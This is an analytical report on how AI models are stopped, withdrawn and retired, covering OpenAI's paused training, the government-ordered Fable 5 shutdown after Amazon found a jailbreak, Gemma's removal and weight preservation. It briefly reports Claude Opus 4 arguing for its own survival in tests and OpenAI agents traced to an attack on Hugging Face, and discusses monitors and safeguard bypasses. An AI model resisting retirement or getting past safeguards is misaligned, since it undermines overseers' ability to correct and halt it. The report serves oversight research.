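When OpenAI paused internal work, it had no customers to compensate and no cloud partners to call, so this should have been the easiest kind of stop. That makes the delays in September more worrying. Help Net Security had reported in August that OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if nobody cleared an alert within 30 minutes. If that rule applied to the run on 20 September, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours, even though it controlled the system completely. The retirement policies have no such deadline, and this rule is the closest to one in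 any of these cases. However, it covers only work inside the company. The engineers who were unsure whether to stop one training run would have found it harder to switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Staff can also object to interruptions, though they have less power than customers. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a session and ask the user to review it before letting the model continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often. That is reasonable if most of the alarms are false, but like customers' complaints, it favors fewer interruptions.

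When OpenAI announced the September pause, it set conditions for ending it. The company would check that it had closed the gap, test its systems further, and resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. These terms were firmer than those for GPT-4o, whose future depended on usage. But OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them, and it did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, 22 days after it had. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had reviewed earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

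## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a model switched off by government order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, under protest. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. OpenAI and xAI had stopped their own systems when they judged it necessary, but Anthropic had to carry out a government order within hours, on every platform that sold the model. This makes the shutdown the closest so far to a rehearsal for an emergency halt.

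### From launch to letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

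Amazon was selling Fable 5 on Bedrock when its researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it on Thursday 11 June. It isn't clear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

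Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Politico reported that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow, and that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told him on one call that he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its public statements about the affair.

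The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. The second claim seems to conflict with the calls. Both could be true if officials had discussed the jailbreak without describing it as a threat to national security, but Amodei must have known by Friday afternoon that they wanted something done.

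The 90-minute figure is also uncertain. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), published a month later by the law firm Spencer Fane, gives the same figure but may be repeating press reports. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

### What the order required

The letter came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, and was signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports without first publishing a rule. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* traces the order to a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and to a section of the export regulations. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic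 Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic failed to comply.

Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, because export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export".

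The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been quick, but foreigners living in the United States would still have had access. Business customers were even harder to check because their software sends requests on behalf of staff who have no direct contact with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that compliance could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that call the model. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties, and switching the models off was the only safe option it could carry out in an evening.

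Officials may well have expected this. If Sacks's account is right, the government had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether, and the order had the same result because no hosted service could obey it selectively.

Several lawyers doubt that the law permits such an order. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review finds the legal case weakest on the idea of "release", because people who use a hosted model receive its answers but not the model itself. Commerce could have argued that individual answers were the controlled exports, but it placed the licence requirement on the two models, and BIS has previously said that potential access to something does not count as release. In principle, the department could instead have added the models to its list of controlled items.

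Members of Congress also had doubts. In a letter of 18 June, they told Lutnick that the order appeared to be a significant new use of his powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none were required to (S&P Global, 2026).

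None of this slowed the shutdown. Anthropic complied before disputing the order, as most companies would rather than keep serving a product the government had just declared a threat. An order with a disputed legal basis can probably take a model offline as fast as one with a sound basis, at least the first time.

### The evening of 12 June

Four notices and one home-made test show when the shutdown took effect. Most of the times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), four hours ahead of Eastern time in June. IsDown, a service that copies other companies' status pages, has a notice of Anthropic's suspension. *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates it to 00:50 UTC on 13 June, which was 8:50 p.m. on 12 June in Washington. IsDown's list of incidents (2026) gives 00:50 UTC on 12 June, which would be the evening before the order. The list also puts other early-morning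 UTC incidents at the end of the previous day, so its dates must follow an American calendar.

AWS posted its notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern, according to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions.

Neither notice shows when requests began to fail. The best evidence for that is *13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026). Willison still had access through Anthropic's app and its coding tool at 9:01 p.m., eleven minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension, so he wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting through the API about once a minute. The script received an answer at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59 p.m.

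Other companies pass customers' requests on to Anthropic or Amazon. The small reseller APIYI announced in *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026) that it was stopping supply because Anthropic and AWS had, and the time on the notice corresponds to 10:25 p.m. Eastern. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify, a web hosting company, posted at 4:25 a.m. that requests were failing. The cloud company Vercel announced a suspension for all users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, but gave no time. GitHub (2026) added a note dated 12 June to its launch announcement, saying it had suspended the model everywhere in Copilot that day.

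| Event | Eastern time | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Letter reaches Anthropic | 5:21 p.m., 12 June | |
| Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 8:50 p.m. | 3 h 29 min |
| AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 9:26 p.m. | 4 h 5 min |
| Willison's API requests start to fail | 9:59 p.m. | 4 h 38 min |
| APIYI announces its pause | 10:25 p.m. | 5 h 4 min |
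| Netlify reports failing requests | 4:25 a.m., 13 June | 11 h 4 min |
| GitHub suspends the model in Copilot | 12 June, no hour given | Not known |
| Vercel suspends the model | No time given | Not known |

The execution interval on Anthropic's own API was therefore about four hours and 38 minutes, at least for one customer. Others may have lost access earlier or later, since providers often change their servers in stages. If Anthropic really had 90 minutes from the letter's arrival, the deadline was 6:51 p.m., and the company missed it by more than three hours.

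Little of that time can have gone on the technical work of switching the model off. The error Willison received named the model, recommended Opus 4.8 and linked to Anthropic's statement, so engineers had written the message before they made the change. Anthropic probably spent the hours reading the letter, deciding whether any narrower measure would comply with it, and warning partners and customers. It refused requests at the gateway, but the evidence doesn't show whether it also cleared the model from its chips that night. Anthropic's announcement came 69 minutes before Willison's requests failed, so a status page that reports a model as suspended is weak evidence that it has stopped answering requests.

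For Bedrock, the notice gives only the time at which AWS told customers. Anthropic must have made its request earlier, and the withdrawal may have taken effect later. There appears to be no public time-stamped notice for Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, although Google Cloud had offered Fable 5 since launch day. The later notices from resellers and gateways matter less, because these companies depend on a model running elsewhere and their customers lost it when the source stopped. Netlify's notice came more than six hours after Willison's first error and reads as if the company had just discovered the problem.

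AWS had promised to keep Fable 5 on Bedrock for at least a year, but withdrew it three days later at Anthropic's request. According to the AWS notice, the model was removed from every region on the evening of the request, whereas routine retirements vary by region. The circumstances favoured a quick withdrawal, because Amazon had itself raised the alarm about the jailbreak and a government order backed the request. Without an order, a partner that thought the developer was overreacting might ask for more time.

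### What customers met

API requests to Fable 5 failed with the kind of error normally returned when something doesn't exist, and customers had to change the model name in their software themselves. In Anthropic's own products, sessions already running ended in errors, and new ones opened on Opus 4.8. Google Cloud advertises Fable 5 for work that can run for days, and the model had been available for three days, so some customers probably lost jobs that had been running since launch.

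At 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison's first error, Anthropic's status page recorded elevated errors on the substitute model, Opus 4.8. The surge of displaced users may have caused these errors, but Opus 4.8 had already had several such incidents in the previous two weeks. It is unclear whether Anthropic had enough spare capacity for the displaced users.

The shutdown caused far less trouble than switching off an older model on a Monday morning would have. It came on a Friday evening in the United States, and few customers had rebuilt anything important around a model released that Tuesday. Copilot's business users could not select Fable 5 unless an administrator had switched it on.

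Customers had no obvious grounds to claim that anyone had broken a promise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that most agreements with AI providers broadly permit suspension for regulatory compliance. Anthropic's agreements very probably do too, despite its 60-day minimum notice.

### How the models came back

Over the weekend Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to meet White House officials. Two weeks later the government began to allow the models back into use, starting with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts the number of organisations at roughly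 100, all American.

The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic therefore only had to know which organisation it was serving and no longer needed to know each person's nationality, the requirement that had forced the general shutdown. The same exemption could not have worked for Fable 5, whose customers included anyone with an account.

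On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a letter to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return the next day to users worldwide on its API platform, its app and its coding and office tools. Some accounts give the length as 18 days, measured from the order to the end of the controls, and others give 19, measured from the order to the return of Fable 5 on 1 July.

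Anthropic promised access "as quickly as possible" on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Access returned quickly on Amazon Bedrock, where the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod got a response from Fable 5 at 2:50 a.m. Eastern on 1 July, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS listed the model as active in five regions, up from two when Classmethod had checked on 10 June. But only the route that keeps requests within the United States worked. The global route returned errors, and a separate Bedrock service that accepts requests in Anthropic's own format did not recognise the model in any of the five regions. Classmethod hadn't tried that service before the shutdown, so the failure may have been unrelated to the shutdown.

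Microsoft made Claude on Foundry generally available on 29 June, the day before the controls ended, while Fable 5 was still off, a contrast Virtualization Review remarked on. The dates of Fable 5's return to Foundry and Google Cloud are harder to establish. It did return to Google Cloud, which now lists it with a retirement date no earlier than 8 June 2027.

AWS announced the stop for all its regions at once, but service resumed route by route. Refusing requests is quick, while restoring the model probably required AWS to find chips for it again and set up each route that customers use.

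### What Anthropic changed and what it promised

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases. When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic says it tells users when this happens, but Info-Tech Research Group warned that the handover was silent. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Info-Tech advised companies to test Fable 5 again before relying on it. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to pay for it with usage credits.

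Anthropic also committed to giving designated government agencies early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that the agencies can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its intelligence on misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic presents these as a mixture of work it was already doing and new proposals. Info-Tech describes them as what Anthropic gave in return for restoration. Lutnick's letter of 26 June gives Info-Tech's reading some support, because it cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases immediately before granting the exemption for Mythos 5. The government's direct bargaining power came from the controls, and the negotiators are unlikely to have ignored them during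 two weeks of talks.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft would score each jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic would begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It will also monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. This is faster and more specific than anything in the retirement policies, but it gives no deadline in hours, and Anthropic could meet the commitment by adding a new classifier without withdrawing the model.

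Info-Tech reported that OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June to about 20 organisations whose names it had shared with the government, at the administration's request. Sam Altman called the arrangement reasonable but "not optimal". A government veto before launch can avoid a shutdown afterwards, but it doesn't help with faults found only once the public is using the model.

### Whether the order was justified

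Officials had reason to take a hole in Fable 5's safeguards seriously because the underlying model was Mythos 5. Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos 5's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. White House officials told Politico that they had used export controls as a last resort, after asking Anthropic for hours to work with them. Sacks wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 would return as soon as Anthropic had fixed it.

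Semafor also reported a more alarming reason for the order, the government's suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks. The company required 30 days' retention of Fable 5 customer data to investigate this kind of misuse, so it should have been able to search its records for the technique. Without a published result of such a search, the suspicion does little to justify the order.

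On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the bypass had exposed a few minor, known flaws, which models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

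By 30 June Anthropic had fuller evidence, and it reported that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, however, every older and weaker model given the same task could do it too, down to Claude Haiku 4.5. Info-Tech describes these tests as a joint exercise with the government and Amazon, but Anthropic says only that it worked with both to review the report and the evidence. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that the company's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is a fair summary, one part of the department disagreed with the alarm that another part had raised.

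Mishcon de Reya was more critical, pointing out that Anthropic had marketed its Mythos models as exceptionally dangerous and then defended itself by arguing that the abilities on display were commonplace. Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, and it says Amazon's technique bypassed only that margin, while the dangerous abilities stayed blocked. If so, the two positions are compatible. But outsiders couldn't check this on 12 June, and officials who had spent months hearing how dangerous Mythos was had reason to doubt it.

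The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier. This fits Sacks's claim that officials had only wanted a repair, but it fits equally well with the view that the fault was narrow and needed a narrow repair, which Anthropic could have made while the model stayed in service. Stopping the model was defensible as a judgement made overnight with little information. Keeping Fable 5 off for another 18 days is harder to defend if the tests were as clear as Anthropic reports, unless the government was also holding out for the commitments.

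Suspicion about the government's motives made matters worse. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to Mishcon, a federal judge ruled the directive unenforceable and found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish the company. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the same administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. If even sympathetic observers can read the order as revenge, it does little to show that governments should have the power to switch off a model.

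In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It didn't say how quickly the process should work, which is the hard part. Establishing the technical facts in this case took two weeks. Officials who had to wait that long could not act in time against a jailbreak that criminals were already exploiting. A workable statute would probably have to let officials stop a model first, as they did with the letter of 12 June, but require them to prove their case soon afterwards, with a deadline after which the order lapses.

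Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that AI companies would become less open with the government about their models over the longer term. After Amazon's report, a company that finds a flaw in a partner's model knows that telling officials may lead to its own customers losing the model within a day.

### Reactions abroad

Foreign governments and companies had even less say than Anthropic. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI had become infrastructure as essential as electricity, and that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. After three days, few of them can have depended on it heavily, but the complaint was about future shutdowns.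 Axios reported that allies had also lost cyber capabilities when Mythos 5 became unavailable.

Mishcon de Reya advised British companies to find out which of their essential processes rely on a single American model, and to ask what would happen if that model became unavailable at 48 hours' notice or less. The British government has announced a £500 million fund for domestic AI, but the firm judged that no British model came close to Fable 5 and that none would soon.

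Americans lost access that night along with everyone else, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Nationality mattered more when access was restored. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 from 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over when to restore access for its other American partners and its international ones.

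## Copies that stay after a model is withdrawn

Anthropic could bring Claude Fable 5 back after 19 days because it had kept the model's weights. Anyone who still has a copy of a withdrawn model's weights can run it again. For a hosted model, that is normally the developer and perhaps a cloud partner, but if the developer has published the weights, it could be almost anyone.

### Gemma after AI Studio

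Google has published the weights of its Gemma models since February 2024, and some of the models are small enough to run on a phone. It also offered Gemma in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models.

On 29 October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained at a Senate hearing that Gemma had invented accusations against a conservative activist. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive that the model had also made up an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, with links to news stories that did not exist. She asked for a written answer by 6 November and told Google to shut the model down "until you can control it".

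Fox News published the story on Friday 31 October, in Miller's *Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation* (2025). That night Google announced on X that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* dates the post 1 November, probably because of time zones. Google did not mention the details of Blackburn's letter, according to a TechCrunch article that her office reprinted in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025). Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended.

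Google acted about a day after the date on the letter. It did not tell VentureBeat whether developers would keep the projects they had built with Gemma in AI Studio.

Google used the mildest of the four kinds of withdrawal, removing Gemma from a menu. It kept Gemma available through its API, so its own servers could still run the model Blackburn had complained about. Developers who had downloaded the weights could run it without Google's servers.

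Blackburn made the same point in a second letter, which her office described on 21 November in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She wrote that developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications and that the model "has not been contained". She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though this was probably the number of downloads, which is higher than the number of people. Google's *Gemma 4* reports over 400 million downloads across all generations of the model by the following spring, and more than 100,000 variants made by other people.

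Google could also have closed its API and taken down its official download pages, but neither step would have removed existing copies. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, anyone with the weights may pass them on if they pass on the restrictions too. Google can end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete every copy. But a developer does not obviously break the terms when their copy of Gemma gives a false answer about a senator. Even if they did, Google would have to find the copy and perhaps go to court. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that it cannot revoke for users who comply with it.

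Google's first technical report on the models, *Gemma* (2024), already attributed its emphasis on safety to "the irreversible nature of this release". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the developer of a closed model can, at least in theory, block access to it, while a developer that publishes weights gives up exclusive control. According to Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), the company set a higher bar in safety tests for Gemma than for its hosted models because it had fewer ways to limit harm after release. It expected the release to add very little to overall AI risk, since more capable systems were already available.

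That was a reasonable judgement about a model of Gemma's ability, and other models make up facts too. It would be much harder to defend for a model that could do serious damage, because people might discover the danger only after millions of downloads.

The same permanence protects users. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software projects cope with retirements, points out that programmers can keep an old version of a software library but not a retired API model. Developers who have Gemma on their own machines can keep it too, and they lost nothing in the events of 31 October.

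The removal probably reduced the misuse Google had described, because somebody who wants to ask a chatbot about a politician is more likely to open a website than to download weights. It did little about false answers in other companies' products, which was Blackburn's complaint. A newer version of Gemma was in AI Studio 153 days after the removal. The Next Web (2026) reported on 2 April that developers could use the two largest Gemma 4 models there.

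### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

Four days after Google removed Gemma, Anthropic published a commitment to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models that Anthropic deploys for "significant internal use" from then on, even if customers never see them, but Anthropic doesn't define "significant". It doesn't cover models that Anthropic trains and abandons or, on the most natural reading, internal models it had already stopped using.

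Anthropic keeps copies of withdrawn models partly because users and researchers want it to, but its unusual reason is safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, especially when its replacement did not share its values. Anthropic tries to train its models to respond better to such situations. It also wants to make real retirements less troubling to them, on the theory that a model has less reason to resist a retirement that isn't final. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

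The safety argument is plausible, but Anthropic offers no evidence that knowing about the promise makes a model behave better. Preservation may also fail to address a model's objection to its successor's values, since a stored file has no influence over what the successor does. But keeping the file costs very little. Even the weights of Ant Group's GLM-5.2 would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive.

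Anthropic has also begun interviewing models before retiring them and keeping the transcripts with the weights. It records any preferences a model expresses but does not promise to act on them. In the pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

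In an ordinary retirement, Anthropic refuses requests for the model and probably unloads it, but deletes nothing. Only Anthropic can restart the model on its own platform. Amazon and Google presumably have working copies for as long as they serve it.

The promise is of limited use to former customers, such as researchers, because they cannot require Anthropic to run the model again. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. In 256 cases, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. Of the 172 papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5, a third appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

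Some of those papers may mention a model without relying on its answers, so the share of results at risk is probably below 41.6%. But a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment on Sonnet 3.5 can no longer get the model from Anthropic in the ordinary way, though the company has promised to keep it. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

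Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available, although it was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. On 25 February 2026, seven weeks after the retirement date, Anthropic announced that the model would stay in its paid app and that the company intended to approve requests for API access liberally.

In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in writing about subjects it chose itself. Anthropic suggested a blog and arranged for it to write a weekly essay for at least three months. Staff post the essays by hand and can veto them, but do not edit them. Anthropic warns that such interviews are an imperfect guide to a model's preferences, because the answers can depend on context and on how much the model trusts the company.

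Anthropic therefore retired Opus 3 only in the sense that it refused ordinary API requests for the model. It kept Opus 3 in the paid app, so it can't have unloaded the model permanently, and nobody needed to restart it. A customer who read only Anthropic's definition of "retired" would have assumed that Opus 3 was no longer available.

Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 running partly because many people were fond of it. At least one OpenAI researcher had treated users' fondness for GPT-4o as a reason to retire it. These views can be reconciled, since Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it came out, while OpenAI had publicly admitted faults in GPT-4o. But popularity is a risky reason to keep a model running, because the habits that win users over can also harm them.

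Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, citing cost. The commentator Mowshowitz praised its original commitment for going further than anything he had seen at other AI labs, but said the company still had to find practical ways to preserve some access to old models.

### Dedicated capacity at OpenAI

Some developers may be able to keep using a withdrawn OpenAI model by buying dedicated capacity, which normally means chips reserved for one customer. OpenAI doesn't list the price, the qualifying models or how long an arrangement can last in its deprecation policy, so developers have to ask the sales team.

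In August 2026, the OpenAI page that offered access to models after shutdown still defined a shutdown as the point at which a model is "no longer accessible". By mid-November, OpenAI had narrowed the definition to the standard API. The newer wording is more accurate, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell from a shutdown date whether the model has stopped running.

In *Request for Continued Access to o1-2024-12-17 via Vercel AI Gateway*, a user asked Vercel, a reseller, to take up the offer and buy dedicated capacity for o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI was due to shut down on 23 October 2026. The user offered to pay a premium and argued that Vercel could make an arrangement that individuals could not afford alone. If the user is right about the price, dedicated capacity mostly benefits large companies. A reseller could also use it to restore many people's access to a retired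 model, if OpenAI allowed it.

When a customer has reserved chips for a retired model, OpenAI keeps the model running on those chips but refuses requests for it on its standard service. If nobody pays to keep a model, OpenAI has good reason to clear it from its chips completely. In either case, only OpenAI or a partner still running the model, such as Microsoft, could restart it, because customers buy computing power and do not receive the weights. OpenAI must keep the weights of at least some retired models, because it sells continued access to them. Unlike Anthropic, it has not promised in its deprecation policy to keep any retired model's weights for a particular time.

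### Reversible in both directions

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o five days after withdrawing it in August 2025 because it had not deleted the model. Fable 5 is a stronger example of why keeping a copy matters, because evidence Anthropic later published suggests that the shutdown was at least partly a mistake. If executives and officials know they can undo a halt, they may also be more willing to order one before they are certain it is needed. And if a model has done harm, investigators need the weights to find out why.

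Saved weights also make it possible to restart a model that should stay withdrawn. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o when customers objected to its removal, although the company had already acknowledged faults in the model. A company's new owners might take a danger less seriously than the people who withdrew the model. A thief could also copy the weights, which can still be valuable after the company stops serving the model.

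Anthropic's promise has no exception for a model that turns out to be too dangerous to keep. Read literally, it would require the company to store such a model for as long as the company exists. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues list destroying data and systems among a developer's possible responses.

However, deletion offers less protection than it seems to, because a developer that still has its training data and methods can build a similar model, and there was no way to delete every copy of Gemma. For most faults, including flattery and invented accusations, keeping the weights is the better choice, since the company may have misjudged the problem or may find a way to fix it. The case for deletion is strongest when a model has a dangerous ability, the company cannot be sure of protecting the weights, and nobody needs the model for research.

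A developer could also encrypt the weights of a model it had halted and give an outside body one of the keys, so that the company could not load the model without that body's agreement. This would enforce the independent review that O'Brien and colleagues want before any redeployment, while still letting the developer reverse a mistaken halt. Neither Anthropic's preservation promise nor OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity includes such a condition, so each company can decide by itself to run a retired model again.

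## How far these cases bear on an emergency halt

Some researchers count retirement procedures as evidence that companies could stop a dangerous model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models already in use, looked for an off-switch in cloud companies' documentation and credited four companies with a partial one. For AWS and OpenAI, the evidence was their routine warnings to customers before a model retires. But giving six months' warning shows very little about how fast a company could stop a model in an emergency. Still, a retirement and an emergency halt both end with a gateway refusing requests. How much that shared step matters depends on which parts of an emergency halt take the most time.

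### Five stages of a stop

Stopping a deployed model takes five stages. Detection lasts from when a fault reaches users until someone who can act on it, or warn those who can, recognises it. Decision lasts until a person with authority chooses to stop the model. The order stage lasts until the operator accepts an instruction to stop it, which should take minutes inside a company but can take much longer between a government and a company. Execution lasts until requests on the developer's own platform fail or go to a safer version. Spread lasts until partner platforms have done the same.

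OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update and the Fable 5 shutdown have the fullest published timings. For Fable 5, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) covers the hours before the Commerce Department's letter. Amazon phoned senior officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called them that evening or the next morning. According to one Anthropic source, the 90-minute deadline began with a phone call from the government at 1 p.m. on Friday. If so, it passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before Anthropic received a written order.

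| Stage | GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 3 days from the start of the rollout | About 2 days from release to Amazon's call; the hour of Amazon's discovery is unknown |
| Decision | Less than a day, from Sunday to Monday | Less than a day, from Thursday night to 1 p.m. on Friday |
| Order | Not published | 4 h 21 min, from the phone call to the letter |
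| Execution | About 24 hours | 4 h 38 min, from the letter to the first failure Willison recorded |
| Spread to partners | None reported | Unknown; AWS announced its withdrawal 4 h 5 min after the letter |

Detection took the longest in both cases. OpenAI spent about one of the five days replacing the model. Fable 5 was on sale for three and a half days, and Anthropic spent less than five hours at the end of that period carrying out the order.

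Detection and decision are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update before launch. If those doubts count as detection, the company had its warning before most users received the update, and it lost time because it trusted other evidence more.

Luck also sped up detection in June. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write that the moment that triggered the crackdown came "almost by accident", while Amazon's researchers were stress-testing a new model. A subtler flaw in a model that nobody was testing could stay hidden for months. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt machines, recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack on its systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until someone traces an attack to a model, the model's developer has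 no reason to halt it.

In June the order stage took almost as long as execution. Requests did not fail until nearly nine hours after the 1 p.m. call, and for about half of that time Anthropic and the government were still arguing about whether to withdraw the model.

OpenAI took about five times as long as Anthropic to carry out its withdrawal, because it kept the service running while it swapped the model. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a 29 April post in which Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day.

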